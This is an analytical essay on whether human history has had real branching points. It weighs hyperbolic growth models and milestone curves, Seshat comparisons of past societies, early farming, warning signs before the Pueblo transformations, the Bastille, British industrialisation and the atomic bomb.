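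The estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before, unless shocks intervene. Of twenty simulated histories that begin in 10,000 BCE, one explodes by 3000 BCE, and some still haven't by 5000 CE. In simulations that start from actual 2019 output, the median explosion date is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

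Chance therefore moves the explosion by thousands of years in this model but hardly ever prevents it. That result depends heavily on where the series begins. Starting from 10,000 BCE, the probability that the explosion never happens is less than one in a billion. When Roodman added three estimates for earlier dates, going back to 1 million BCE, it rose to 97.8 per cent, and only one of 99 simulated histories plotted from that date escaped decline. The model's conclusion about whether early humans faced a real alternative thus depends on three speculative Stone Age figures, and on the assumption that one equation holds both before and after the evolution of language. Roodman prefers the shorter series, partly for that reason.

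He also checked each observation against simulations based only on earlier data. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95 per cent of the simulated paths from 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the earlier data now included the start of industrial growth. Observations since 1990 have been low in the simulated range. If the model were correct, the observations would be spread more evenly across that range, so the industrial revolution was more sudden than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower.

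Recent growth has fallen far short of the curve. A curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 has a growth rate of roughly 6.5 per cent in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of under 4 per cent a year.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because new ideas take time to spread, people change their behaviour, and the energy reaching the earth is limited. To explore such limits, he added natural resources that production uses up to his model. With the same starting values for everything else, the explosion came about a thousand years earlier, but then resources ran out and output fell to zero. He concludes that the human system is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that output might shoot up, most plausibly because of AI, or crash.

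In the simulations, whether the economy booms or collapses depends on how much damage production does to resources, which is a constant in the equations. No small event along the way switches the economy from one path to the other, so the two outcomes are not like branches of a fork. In such a world, people who wanted to avoid the collapse would have to change a lasting condition, and they would have a long time to do it. The width of Roodman's range mainly reflects uncertainty about which constants are right.

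### How much the early figures can bear

All these fits rely on figures that nobody recorded at the time. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He then found very little support for what he called the hyperbolic growth hypothesis, that the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the start of farming until the twentieth century. In a regression on population figures up to 1700, the confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so exponential growth fits about as well.

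Nobody disputes that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution. Garfinkel thinks a single transition lasting a few hundred years explains this at least as well as a trend going back ten thousand years. Foragers who keep moving can't accumulate much capital, and farming societies depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy. He would be surprised if one equation with fixed constants described foraging, farming and industrial economies equally well.

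The evidence that population growth accelerated before 1500 depends heavily on the estimate for the year 0, as an exchange in the comments under the post shows. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that if population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by about 13,000. That is far more than the uncertainty in the estimates allows, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period. But if the figure for the year 0 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same reasoning gives a hundredfold increase, which is quite believable, and the evidence of acceleration before 1500 disappears. Roodman uses a margin of error of 75 per cent in either direction for the year 1.

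Christiano still leaned towards continuous acceleration, because it needs fewer adjustable numbers than a series of separate growth modes and because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data improve. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would also look like acceleration while it was under way. The acceleration after 1500 is also harder to interpret because potatoes and maize from the Americas may have raised population, a boost that was unlikely to happen twice.

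Roodman replied that the relevant threshold for B is 0, not 1. Growth in strict proportion to size requires B = 1, but any value above 0 leads to a finite-time singularity. He is right about the mathematics, but the early data still don't show that B is above 0, because Garfinkel's interval includes values on both sides of 0. Roodman also agreed that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, and that these may all be over. He added that Hanson's version, which has such episodes, still gives reason to expect another.

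Roodman had already tested the effect of errors in the data. When he lowered all the figures by their estimated margins of error, which reduced the oldest most, the median date moved only from 2047 to 2050. When he raised them instead, it moved to 2043. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test shifts every early figure in the same direction, whereas Christiano's example requires only one of them to be wrong.

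The dispute matters for branching because, if growth accelerated smoothly for ten thousand years, no single episode was likely to be decisive. It is more plausible that a one-off transition might not have happened, or might have happened elsewhere. World totals can't show whether either was possible, so that is a question for historians of British industrialisation.

### Milestones since the Milky Way

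A different kind of record counts turning points. The forecaster Theodore Modis listed 27 milestones from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, and Kurzweil used the list in *The Singularity Is Near*. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov separately compiled 20, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Korotayev turned the gaps between milestones into rates, so that a gap of 100 years counts as 0.01 milestones a year, and fitted a curve to each list:

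Modis: rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Panov: rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)

Both curves account for more than 99.8 per cent of the variation. They give a rate of about one milestone per thousand years around the time of Christ and about one per century in the early nineteenth century. They also have the same form as von Foerster's population curve and almost the same date. Korotayev, who at first seriously doubted the choice and dating of the milestones, took this as evidence of a real regularity in the evolution of complexity on earth.

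However, the way people choose milestones could produce the same curve. Suppose somebody lists events from 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago, simply because recent history is better known and seems more important. The gap after each event is half the event's age, so the rate is 2 divided by that age. This is almost exactly Korotayev's formula, with the singularity at the moment the person wrote the list. It requires only that each milestone be about half as old as the one before.

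The actual lists show some signs of this habit. Modis combines the first mammals, birds and dinosaurs in one milestone, 210 million years ago, but lists the discovery of DNA's structure and the sequencing of the human genome separately, 45 years apart.

Korotayev's best argument is that Modis and Panov worked independently and had no source in common. Yet he also shows that their lists differ greatly. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match. If two lists of largely different events give the same curve, the curve can't depend much on which events took place. Two people working independently could easily share a tendency to divide the recent past more finely than the distant past.

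Even a perfect list would help little with branching, because it has no entries for what might have happened instead.

### What is supposed to happen at the date

Korotayev doesn't think technical change will speed up without limit. Population left its curve decades before the predicted date, and he expects the general pace of change to do the same. He reads the date as a sign of an inflection point, the middle of an S-shaped curve, after which change continues at a falling rate. He puts the inflection for population in 1973.

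The population figures support Korotayev's conclusion about population. Extending it to technology is much less secure, because population growth slowed when people chose to have fewer children, and invention has no obvious counterpart to that choice. Korotayev cites several studies of slowing economic and technical growth, but Roodman observes in the account for Open Philanthropy that earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of innovation. In any case, an S-shaped curve and one that goes to infinity each describe a single path, without a branch.

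Akop Nazaretyan, who worked in big history, the study of the past from the Big Bang onwards, went further. In a passage that Korotayev quotes, he described the curve turning vertical around the middle of this century, when the intervals between transitions would shrink to nothing. He interpreted this as a split into several possible futures, which would make the date a branching point.

Korotayev objects that the calculations don't support the premise. Panov's method had put the singularity in 2004, and the other writers Nazaretyan cited had not extended a hyperbolic curve into the future. A more basic problem is that a curve that turned vertical in 2050 would have one course before that year and none afterwards, so nobody could read several futures from it. Nazaretyan's futures need a source other than the curve, as Malinetskiy's four paths did.

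Bellina and colleagues question whether the date of the singularity means anything. They explain growth by the combination of existing elements, such as pairs of people, and calculate it in steps. Their rule for population is that next year's number equals this year's number N plus γN², where γ is about 2 × 10⁻¹². If N starts finite, it stays finite after any number of yearly steps. The singularity appears only when the length of the steps shrinks to zero. For Modis's milestones, the stepwise version puts the next two in 2045 and 2065, while the smooth version breaks down in about 2058.

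They conclude that the date can't be used to predict a slowdown, because nothing in these models represents the limits that would cause one. This counts against Korotayev's interpretation as well as Nazaretyan's. But using steps removes only the infinity, and the growth remains absurd. Under the rule, once population reached about 500 billion, it would double in one year and triple in the next. The rule already overestimates present growth, giving about 120 million extra people a year, while the actual increase between 2020 and 2023 averaged about 75 million.

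The dates also vary with the data and the method:

| Source | What the curve follows | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, years 1 to 1958 | 2026 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Population, 1000 to 2020 | 2084 |
| Roodman | Population, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2175 |
| Roodman | World output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2047 |
| Bellina and colleagues | World output, 700 to 2018 | 2048 |
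| Korotayev | Modis's milestones | 2029 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Modis's milestones | 2058 |
| Korotayev | Panov's milestones | 2027 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Panov's milestones | 2016 |

The two dates for output agree well, but the others don't. The dates for Modis's list differ partly because Bellina and colleagues count the milestones back from 2020, whereas Korotayev reports that Modis took 2000 as the present. This alone moves the date by twenty years. The population dates differ because the two later fits include decades in which growth slowed, which puts their dates much further off. Bellina and colleagues give a margin of less than a year for 2084, but it measures only how closely the points follow the chosen curve and doesn't account for the possibility that the curve is wrong.

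A deeper limitation is that there is only one world total. Before 1500 the continents had little contact with one another, so their separate records could in principle show whether similar beginnings led to similar results. Roodman considered comparing them but decided against it. Eurasia dominates the world figures so much that studying it alone changes little, and for the Americas before European contact his main source has population estimates for only seven dates in more than eleven thousand years.

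## What comparisons between past societies show

The Americas and Eurasia were apart for so long that their histories can be compared as if they were separate trials. If small accidents had decided whether people took up farming or formed states, separate societies should have ended up in different conditions, so lasting differences between them are evidence for branching. If they mostly ended up in the same condition, the accidents can't have mattered much, and that is evidence against it.

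Both inferences can go wrong. Two societies may diverge because one had horses and the other had none, but that is a large difference in conditions and so isn't evidence about the effects of small causes. Societies may also converge because they copied or conquered one another, in which case they are not independent examples. *Evolving the Anthropocene* describes the human past as a tree whose branches keep exchanging customs. The choice of measure also matters, because two societies can have equally large cities and opposite ideas about who should rule.

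### Farming

For more than 95 per cent of our species' existence, people lived by hunting and gathering. As the last ice age ended, people began to domesticate plants and animals, and they did so independently in at least 11 regions, according to Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014) in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*. Most cases date from either 12,000 to 9,000 years ago or 7,000 to 4,000 years ago. *Trans–Holocene Bayesian chronology for tree and field crop use* places four of the regions in the Americas: Mesoamerica, the Andes, the greater Amazon Basin and eastern North America.

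The number of times farming began independently is uncertain, because archaeologists can't always tell an independent start from one that neighbours inspired. *Spread of the cycles* (Lenton and Scheffer, 2024) gives a more cautious minimum of 6 to 10. The American cases are the hardest to attribute to outside influence, since the first farmers in Mexico can't have learned from farmers in Syria or China.

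These people lived in places as different as tropical forests, deserts and high mountains, and Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Unravelling domestication* that no single cause can explain every case. In the Americas people domesticated crops thousands of years before animals, while in Africa, Arabia and India they domesticated animals first. Yet the results were broadly alike. Many crops developed bigger seeds and lost the ability to scatter them without human help. In many regions, settled villages, fast population growth and eventually cities followed.

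Farming also came slowly. Wild cereals drop their grain when it ripens, whereas domesticated ones hold it until someone harvests it. Larson and colleagues report that the domesticated trait took some 2,000 to 4,000 years, or roughly 80 to 160 generations, to become universal in wheat, barley and rice. Nobody living through the change could have seen it as a decision about the future. A bad harvest or a stubborn chief might have delayed it in one valley, but such accidents had a very long time to cancel out.

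Some groups that took up farming could return to foraging. Lenton and Scheffer explain why with a model in which foragers who crowd an area get less food from each extra hour of work, while early farmers with spare land get about as much from each hour as from the last. Farming often yielded fewer calories for the effort at first, so it was worthwhile only above a certain population density, and people could give it up if density fell again. They could no longer do so once their population had outgrown what foraging could feed. For example, if the land around a village of 300 can support only 100 foragers, the village can't abandon its fields unless 200 people leave or starve.

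Archaeologists have found possible examples of such retreats. *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* suggests that people in parts of northern China began cultivating millet and then stopped. The Dadiwan culture in the west may be one example, and there are gaps in the region's record of settlements between about 5400 and 4500 BC. Other claims are weaker. The archaeologist Donald Lathrap described foragers in the Amazon as the wreckage of former farming societies, but *The roles and values of wild foods in agricultural systems* criticises this as a relic of the belief that cultures progress through stages and sometimes regress. Many peoples have farmed and foraged at once, so it isn't always clear what going back to foraging would mean.

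A group that hesitated near the critical density may therefore have faced a real branching point, but the species as a whole probably didn't. If each of the 11 regions had only a one-in-ten chance of taking up farming in any thousand years, a given region would have a 57 per cent chance of doing so over eight thousand years. Luck could decide the outcome in that region, but the chance that no region would take up farming is only about 1 in 10,000. Since farmers lived more densely than foragers and tended to displace them, a few successes were enough to change most of the world.

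These odds are invented. To estimate the real ones, researchers would have to count both the regions where people took up farming and those where people had suitable plants and enough time but never did. Still, people adopted farming repeatedly on separate continents, so it is unlikely that one small event decided whether humanity would farm. For humanity as a whole, farming looks like a threshold that became irreversible, and the most obvious condition these cases shared was a change of climate.

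### A single scale of complexity

States and cities are harder to compare than crops. The largest attempt uses Seshat, a database in which researchers record what historians and archaeologists know about past societies. *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) covers 30 places, three in each of ten world regions. It describes the village, chiefdom, state or empire that occupied each place every hundred years, from the beginnings of farming until just before industrialisation. The descriptions use 51 variables, including the population of the largest city, the number of ranks in the army, and the presence of judges, coins and written histories, which are then combined into nine characteristics.

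To find out whether the nine characteristics vary together, the researchers looked for the weighted sum of them that captures the most variation between societies. This sum captured 77 per cent of the variation, whereas it would have captured little more than a ninth, or 11 per cent, if the characteristics had varied independently.

They also hid all the records from one region at a time, worked out from the other records how the characteristics are related, and used those relationships to predict each characteristic of the hidden societies from the other eight. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The median score was 0.91 for North America and 0.74 for South America, though these regions had only 11 and 5 societies to predict. For Southeast Asia it was 0.08. The American scores are impressive because most of the societies used to make the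 predictions had developed on the other side of an ocean.

This is good evidence of convergence in how the parts of a society fit together. Where people built large cities, they usually had officials and some way of keeping records. But it doesn't show that every society was on its way to large cities. Societies can develop in the same way yet reach very different levels of complexity, and some may stop for good. Turchin and colleagues found large differences in when complexity began to rise quickly and how far it rose, and sharp declines in most of the 30 places.

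The scale, which measures size, administration, writing and money, also leaves out some things people might care about. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that some Australian Aboriginal groups have very complicated marriage rules, which are complex in another sense. The researchers were also still collecting data on whether rulers shared power. If separate civilisations had diverged in liberty or equality, this scale could have failed to show it.

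### Paths that part and meet again

Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) objected in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* that a straight line can capture most of the variation in a wavy curve and still miss the waves. They reanalysed the same data, which they count as 414 records of 285 distinct societies, and plotted the main dimension against the second most important one. The second captures only 6 per cent of the variation, but it separates growth in size from growth in writing, money and other means of handling information.

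On average, societies first grew mainly in size. Writing, money and record-keeping then began to improve faster than size at a score of about −2.5 on the main dimension (where 0 is the average). Shin and colleagues call this point the Scale Threshold. Upper Egypt was near it around 3600 BC. Societies again grew mainly in size from a score of about −0.5, which Upper Egypt had reached by around 2100 BC. The researchers call this second point the Information Threshold and suggest that societies couldn't grow much larger until they had better ways of handling information.

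Societies differed most between the two thresholds and became more alike beyond the second. If this pattern is real, societies between the thresholds could develop in different ways, but their differences did not last and so fail the test of persistence. Shin and colleagues suggest that competition removed the differences, because societies either acquired the traits that helped others survive and expand or disappeared. They also warn that the later similarity may come from the measures, which researchers chose with pre-modern societies in mind, because large states may have reached the top of the scales.

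Some of the convergence came from copying. Japan's Kansai region rose from −0.57 around AD 400 to 1.64 around AD 600, while it was adopting Buddhism, Chinese script and fiscal policies modelled on China's. Its rise was not independent of China's, so comparisons within Eurasia are weaker evidence than comparisons between Eurasia and the Americas.

The Americas provide the best candidate for a lasting divergence. Most of the American societies in the sample never reached the first threshold. Cahokia, a large settlement near modern St Louis, came close around 1200, and only the region of Cuzco, under the Inca, passed the second. Shin and colleagues think most American societies fell short mainly because they lacked animals that could carry people or heavy loads. The Inca had llamas, which could at least carry goods. If they are right, the cause was a large and lasting condition, so the divergence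 is not evidence that small events could decide a civilisation's path.

The sample also leaves out the Maya, the Aztecs and the city of Teotihuacan, although Mesoamerica was one of the places where people invented writing independently. Including them might make the contrast much weaker. Europeans cut short the independent development of American societies in the sixteenth century, so nobody knows whether the difference would have lasted.

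### What the database can support

The Seshat records also seem to fall into two groups. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, analysed 271 past societies and found two clearly separate clusters, which contained five smaller ones. One would expect two clusters if societies had two attractors and passed quickly between them. Shin and colleagues also found two clusters but concluded that the pattern was probably an artefact. Records for different regions begin at different dates and levels of complexity, and many start low, so low scores can accumulate even if nothing kept those societies at that level.

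Missing evidence is a more general problem. Turchin and colleagues had no usable value for 3,700 of about 21,000 data points (about 18 per cent). Small and early societies left fewer traces, so dropping every incomplete record would have discarded nearly half the data and left only one observation for all of Australia and Oceania. They instead filled the gaps many times over with plausible values and checked that the results held up.

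They rejected the simpler method of treating an unknown trait as absent, because it biases the results. Researchers on a later Seshat project reported in 2019 that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing arose only after societies had become large. They retracted the paper in 2021 after critics showed that the analysis had counted missing evidence as absence. A society without writing leaves little evidence of its gods, so this treatment made such beliefs seem to arise later than they may have.

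Agreement between studies is also weaker evidence when they share data. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* counts eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which draw on the Seshat database, so an error in Seshat's coding could affect all six.

### Whether there was an Axial Age

After the Second World War, the philosopher Karl Jaspers argued that the turning point of human history was a single period between 800 and 200 BCE, which he called the Axial Age. In those centuries, thinkers in China, India, Iran, Israel-Palestine and Greece supposedly began to question rulers and customs and to preach a morality for everyone. The Axial Age is one of the few proposed turning points for all humanity that are old enough for researchers to check the claim against what came before and after.

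*A Systematic Assessment of "Axial Age" Proposals Using Global Comparative Historical Evidence* (Mullins, Hoyer and colleagues, 2018) used the Seshat database to test the idea of an Axial Age. It divided the idea into twelve traits, covering moral teachings, the status of rulers and the use of formal law, and recorded century by century whether each was present in ten regions, half of them outside Jaspers's list. Important traits appeared hundreds and sometimes thousands of years too early to fit the idea, including in Egypt and Turkey, which weren't on the list.

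The traits also didn't appear together, and they didn't always last. Buddhism was popular in Japan by the sixth century CE, but the Japanese still regarded their rulers as divine. In Italy, the spread of Christianity strengthened moral teaching while government became more autocratic. This is strong evidence against a single event having transformed many societies together. It also weakens the claim that the changes persisted, although the ideas clearly had a long influence.

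A defender of the Axial Age could reply that the real change was in how people thought. Mullins and colleagues agree that they couldn't measure this directly, and recording a moral idea only as "present" or "absent" can't show whether it grew stronger. But historians have much less evidence for testing a claim that covers only private habits of thought.

### Warnings before the Pueblo transformations

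To study a transition closely, researchers need records from every year rather than every century. The Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest left such records in the timbers of their houses, because tree rings show when each tree was felled. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, used these dates to trace construction from about AD 500 to 1300. Five times in that period, building activity collapsed and people changed where they lived, how they built and what pottery they made.

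Scheffer and colleagues looked for the critical slowing down that can precede a bifurcation. They removed the long-term trend and measured how closely each year's building resembled the previous year's. Both this resemblance and the size of the fluctuations grew in the decades before every collapse except the last. They compared the trends in resemblance with those in 1,000 artificial series that had the same mix of fast and slow fluctuations, and estimated the probability of such a result by chance at 0.0038.

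Their explanation is a model of discontent:

A(next year) = tanh(P + cA + noise)

Here A is the average attitude, from −1 (content) to +1 (wanting change), P is the severity of problems such as hunger or violence, and c is how strongly people are influenced by each other's opinions. The function tanh converts any number to one between −1 and +1. If c is below 1, attitudes shift smoothly as problems worsen. If c is 1.5 and there is no noise, most people stay content until P reaches about 0.21, when the average jumps from −0.58 to 0.92. P would then have to fall to −0.21 for most people to become content again.

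This is a fold, so a society that leaves its current state has only one other state to move to. It still explains why the same drought might be harmless in one decade and disastrous in another. Poor years for maize occurred in every period, usually without a collapse, and in one case building declined before the great drought of the mid-1100s began. Scheffer and colleagues conclude that social strain mostly determined which shocks mattered.

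Scheffer and colleagues identified the collapses by eye and studied only the periods that ended in one. Their statistics can therefore show that warning signs came before collapses, but not how often the same signs appear when no collapse follows.

The last transition was the most dramatic. Building declined from the 1270s during a severe downturn in climate, and the remaining farmers left the Four Corners area for the south and south-east. Scheffer and colleagues found no clear warning in the timbers and attribute the departure largely to outside pressures. Yet *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* reports that settlement sizes became much more variable before the upheaval at Mesa Verde, in the same area, and also more variable before a much milder change among the Zuni. A warning can evidently appear in one measure but not another, and it does not necessarily signal a catastrophe.

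Even if each of these transitions could have gone another way, none of them determined the future for long, since another followed within a century or two. They also had little effect on people elsewhere. While the Pueblo farmers were abandoning their villages, the societies of Europe and China were developing independently.

### Ranking the great transitions

Other writers compare transitions rather than societies, and identify the most important ones. In *Not an Ordinary Tipping Point*, the archaeologist Sander van der Leeuw names three: mastering matter (which took a couple of million years), harnessing fossil energy (about two centuries), and the present transfer of information processing from people to machines. Lenton and Scheffer name four earlier revolutions, in fire, farming, complex states and industry. The historian David Christian counts eight thresholds of growing complexity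 since the Big Bang, the last two being farming and the modern world.

The lists disagree partly because they rank different things. Farming has its own place on two of them but not on van der Leeuw's, which sorts history by matter, energy and information. Evidence about ancient farming could not show that either choice is wrong. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* describes a similar dispute over the old sequence of bands, tribes, chiefdoms and states, which critics say forces an enormous variety of societies into four ranked categories.

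A scheme becomes testable when its author says in what order events should have happened, or how a transition works. Lenton and Scheffer claim that complex states needed productive farming first. A large, lasting state of foragers would refute that claim, and the Seshat records would be a good place to look for one. Van der Leeuw cites a rough estimate that a technological generation now lasts five or six years, while people need up to fifteen years to adapt. Researchers could measure both periods over time to see whether the gap is growing.

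Nobody can yet check the claim that the present transition ranks among the top three, because most of the transition's consequences lie in the future and can't yet be compared with those of fossil fuels.

### When there is only one run

Past societies can be compared because they were separate, but that separation also kept any one event from deciding the course of the whole species. Events at Cahokia, for example, couldn't determine China's future. Van der Leeuw argues that growing connections make the whole world more sensitive to small disturbances in one place. If that is right, a local accident could now change the course of the species, but there would be no unconnected society to show what would have happened without it.

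Once Britain had industrialised, other countries could buy its machines and hire its engineers, and had reason to fear its navy, so their later industrialisation wasn't an independent case. The same is true of every country that built nuclear weapons after the United States. Comparing how connected countries responded to the same technology can still show that governments had choices, but it can't show whether the technology would have appeared in another form, or much later, if the first country had taken a different course.

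## What close study of single episodes shows

World totals and comparisons between societies leave out the decisions people made on particular days. A historian who studies one episode closely can recover some of those decisions, along with the options the same people discussed and rejected. Rejected options are some of the best evidence that an event could have gone differently, and diaries, minutes and recordings sometimes document them as fully as the ones chosen.

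### Junctures, events and counterfactuals

Political scientists call a period of unusual openness a critical juncture. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines it as a relatively short period in which people's choices are substantially more likely to affect the outcome of interest. The period must be short compared with what follows, so a decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome the next year. Anyone who calls a period a critical juncture also has to specify the outcome, since a crisis that remakes a country's party system may leave its form of government unchanged.

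For Capoccia and Kelemen, a critical juncture doesn't have to end in change. If leaders came close to a different choice and then restored the old arrangement, the episode still counts as a critical juncture, with a near miss as the result. Historians who study only the crises that ended in upheaval will misjudge what caused it. Capoccia and Kelemen exclude tipping points caused by slow pressures. If an outcome has been growing steadily more likely for decades, no single moment is especially open to a different one, even if the change itself comes suddenly.

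To compare rival claims, they suggest a score:

(P₁ − P₀)/(1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁/T₀)

Here P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. If T₁ is ten times T₀, a decision that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 scores about 0.76, while one that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores about 0.11. Nobody can measure these probabilities, and Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula only as an aid to thinking. It is still a useful corrective, because the last decision before a dramatic event usually gets the most attention but may have changed the odds very little.

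In *Logics of History*, the historian William Sewell (2005) explains how a local disturbance can become something larger. He defines a historical event as a branching chain of occurrences that contemporaries recognise as notable and that durably transforms structures, meaning the shared ideas and resources that keep social life running as usual. Breaks in routine happen every day, and nearly all of them leave these structures unchanged. When two men fight in a bar, the bouncer usually throws one of them out and the matter ends there. But if one man is white and the other black, the fight may draw in the other drinkers and then the police, and lead to a riot that embitters people across the city.

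Sewell's main case is the fall of the Bastille. On 11 July 1789 Louis XVI dismissed his liberal minister Necker and began to surround Paris with troops. On the morning of the 14th, Parisians seized 30,000 to 40,000 muskets from the Invalides, then went to the Bastille for gunpowder because they had almost none. Nearly a hundred attackers died taking the fortress, which held seven prisoners. The National Assembly, meeting at Versailles, at first saw this as a disaster. The deputies began to praise the violence only when the king withdrew his troops and recalled Necker. Until that summer, "revolution" had meant any great change in the affairs of a state. By 23 July the deputies had accepted the new idea that a people may rightfully rise up and impose a new political system.

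Some of the conditions behind this were accidental. The French word for "the people" could mean either the whole nation or the poor, which made it easier to treat a crowd's violence as the nation's will. Pamphleteers had spent decades describing the Bastille as a dungeon of despotism. If the gunpowder had been in an ordinary warehouse, the crowd might have taken it without giving rise to a new concept.

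Sewell shows convincingly that July 1789 was a turning point, but he doesn't show that it was a branching point. The state was already nearly bankrupt, and the king had conceded that some form of representative government was coming when he called the Estates General.

Counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened otherwise, are easy to abuse, so Capoccia and Kelemen set out rules for them. The alternative should be one that was available and that people might have taken, according to the historian's own theory. It should change as little else as possible (the minimal-rewrite rule). The best candidates are options that the people in charge considered and narrowly rejected. The consequences should follow soon enough for other things to have stayed roughly equal, so asking what would have happened if Louis XVI had kept Necker is less useful for understanding 1889 than August 1789.

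### Why Britain industrialised

British industrialisation, conventionally dated from about 1760 to 1830, is a harder case because it had no single decisive day like 14 July 1789. Historians still disagree about its causes, which matters here because some proposed causes are much larger and more lasting than others.

The economic historian Robert Allen argued that British labour was expensive while coal and capital were cheap. Suppose a machine saves 100 days of labour and costs 80 days' British wages. It is worth buying in Britain, but where wages are half as high, it costs 160 days' wages and isn't. As *The Last Crusade* summarises his view, other nations could not follow until the British had developed machines that suited those nations' prices too. The essay also reports that later historians, including Judy Stephenson and Jane Humphries, have produced evidence that Allen's wage figures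 were mistaken.

Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, compared how well several earlier conditions predicted the share of men working in textiles in each of England's 41 counties in 1831. Low wages in the 1760s, a good supply of mechanics and toolmakers, and access to markets together explained 70 per cent of the variation. A county with 1 per cent more skilled workers had about 2 per cent more textile employment, and one with 1 per cent higher wages had about 6 per cent less. Literacy, local banks and nearness to coal predicted almost nothing.

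Textile mills might have attracted the mechanics, rather than the other way round. To guard against this, the researchers used the mid-century cost of becoming an apprentice watchmaker, which should have been low where metalworking skills were already common, and the result held. They also found that wages and skills explained little in traditional trades such as shoemaking, where technology was hardly changing. This is good evidence about where in England industry grew, but weaker evidence about why England industrialised at all, because every county had the same government and could buy from the same toolmakers. Coal may still have mattered nationally. Kelly and colleagues argue that it helped to create the skills by supplying cheap heat for metalworking over several centuries.

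In *'The Holy Land of Industrialism'* (2021), Mokyr extends the argument about skill to Britain's rivals. In the 1790s the Englishman Henry Maudslay and a Frenchman called Senot both designed lathes for cutting screws. Maudslay trained many of the best engineers of the next generation and left his sons a prosperous business. Nobody built Senot's lathe, and his first name is lost. France had fewer workers than Britain who could put such ideas into practice.

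Another explanation credits political institutions, especially the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the Crown. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) found that productivity started growing too early for the Revolution to have started it. Before 1600, English wages rose when plague killed workers and fell when the population recovered. By 1630 the country had almost the same combination of wages and population as in 1300, so workers had become no more productive. After that, the country could support more people at a given wage. The paper dates the start of productivity growth to about 1600, almost a century before the Revolution, and estimates it at 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. A stronger Parliament may still have helped growth to continue.

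Coal seams, craft skills built up over generations, and productivity growth that began around 1600 are all large and lasting conditions. None of them is a small cause that could have decided the outcome either way in 1760.

### A revolution without a sharp break

The growth figures also support this. In the early 1980s economic historians believed that British output grew by 2.7 per cent a year between 1801 and 1830, and that total factor productivity, the part of growth that more labour and capital cannot explain, rose by 1.3 per cent a year. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) gives 1.62 and 0.19 per cent for 1800 to 1830. Productivity would take about 365 years to double at the newer estimate, rather than about 54 at the older one.

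Steam power added only about 0.014 percentage points a year to British productivity growth between 1760 and 1830, because the technology took so long to develop and spread. The fastest productivity growth of the nineteenth century came after 1856. Dramatic inventions affected only a small part of the economy at first, so cotton spinning could be revolutionised while the economy as a whole grew slowly. But Britain left its old path gradually, over a century, rather than at a single moment.

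Without Britain, France or one of its neighbours would probably have industrialised, but later and more slowly. Mokyr reports a count in which Britain made about 44 per cent of the major inventions between 1750 and 1825, and other countries made the rest. He treats the steam engine as a joint product of British and Continental ingenuity and calls industrialisation ultimately a European phenomenon. It is unclear how long the delay would have been, given how many French designs failed for lack of skilled workers.

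Crafts argued in 1977 that Britain may have industrialised first largely by chance. If two countries each have a fair chance of making a crucial invention first, the fact that one of them did so is weak evidence that it was better prepared. The argument makes Britain's lead look more accidental, but it also makes industrialisation look more likely to have happened without Britain, because it assumes that a second country was nearly ready.

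Mokyr raises the possibility that a victorious Spanish Armada might have turned England into a theocracy and prevented the Industrial Revolution. He suggests that such fairly minor rewrites of history may not be far-fetched. But the Armada sailed in 1588, more than 170 years before the Industrial Revolution's conventional starting date, so the example fails the rule about distance in time. A Spanish victory would also have changed much else, including the prospects of France and the Netherlands.

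Industrialisation easily passes the tests of persistence and scope, since growth has continued for two centuries and has affected almost everyone alive. Who led and when could have been different, and this mattered enormously to the countries that Britain ruled. But the evidence that some small event could have led to a lasting future without industry is poor, so industrialisation, like farming, looks more like a threshold than a branching point.

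### The bomb and the crisis

The invention of nuclear weapons also looks like a threshold, though it took a few years rather than a century. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938 and published the result within weeks. By the following spring, teams in Paris and New York had shown that a splitting nucleus releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei. During the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all investigated a bomb.

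The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, after a project that employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The Soviet Union followed in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. These later successes were not independent of the first, since Soviet spies had stolen the American design and the bombing of Hiroshima had shown that such a weapon would work. The separate wartime projects are better evidence that someone would have built a bomb. Without the war, governments might have refused to spend so much on it, and the first test might have come ten or twenty years later.

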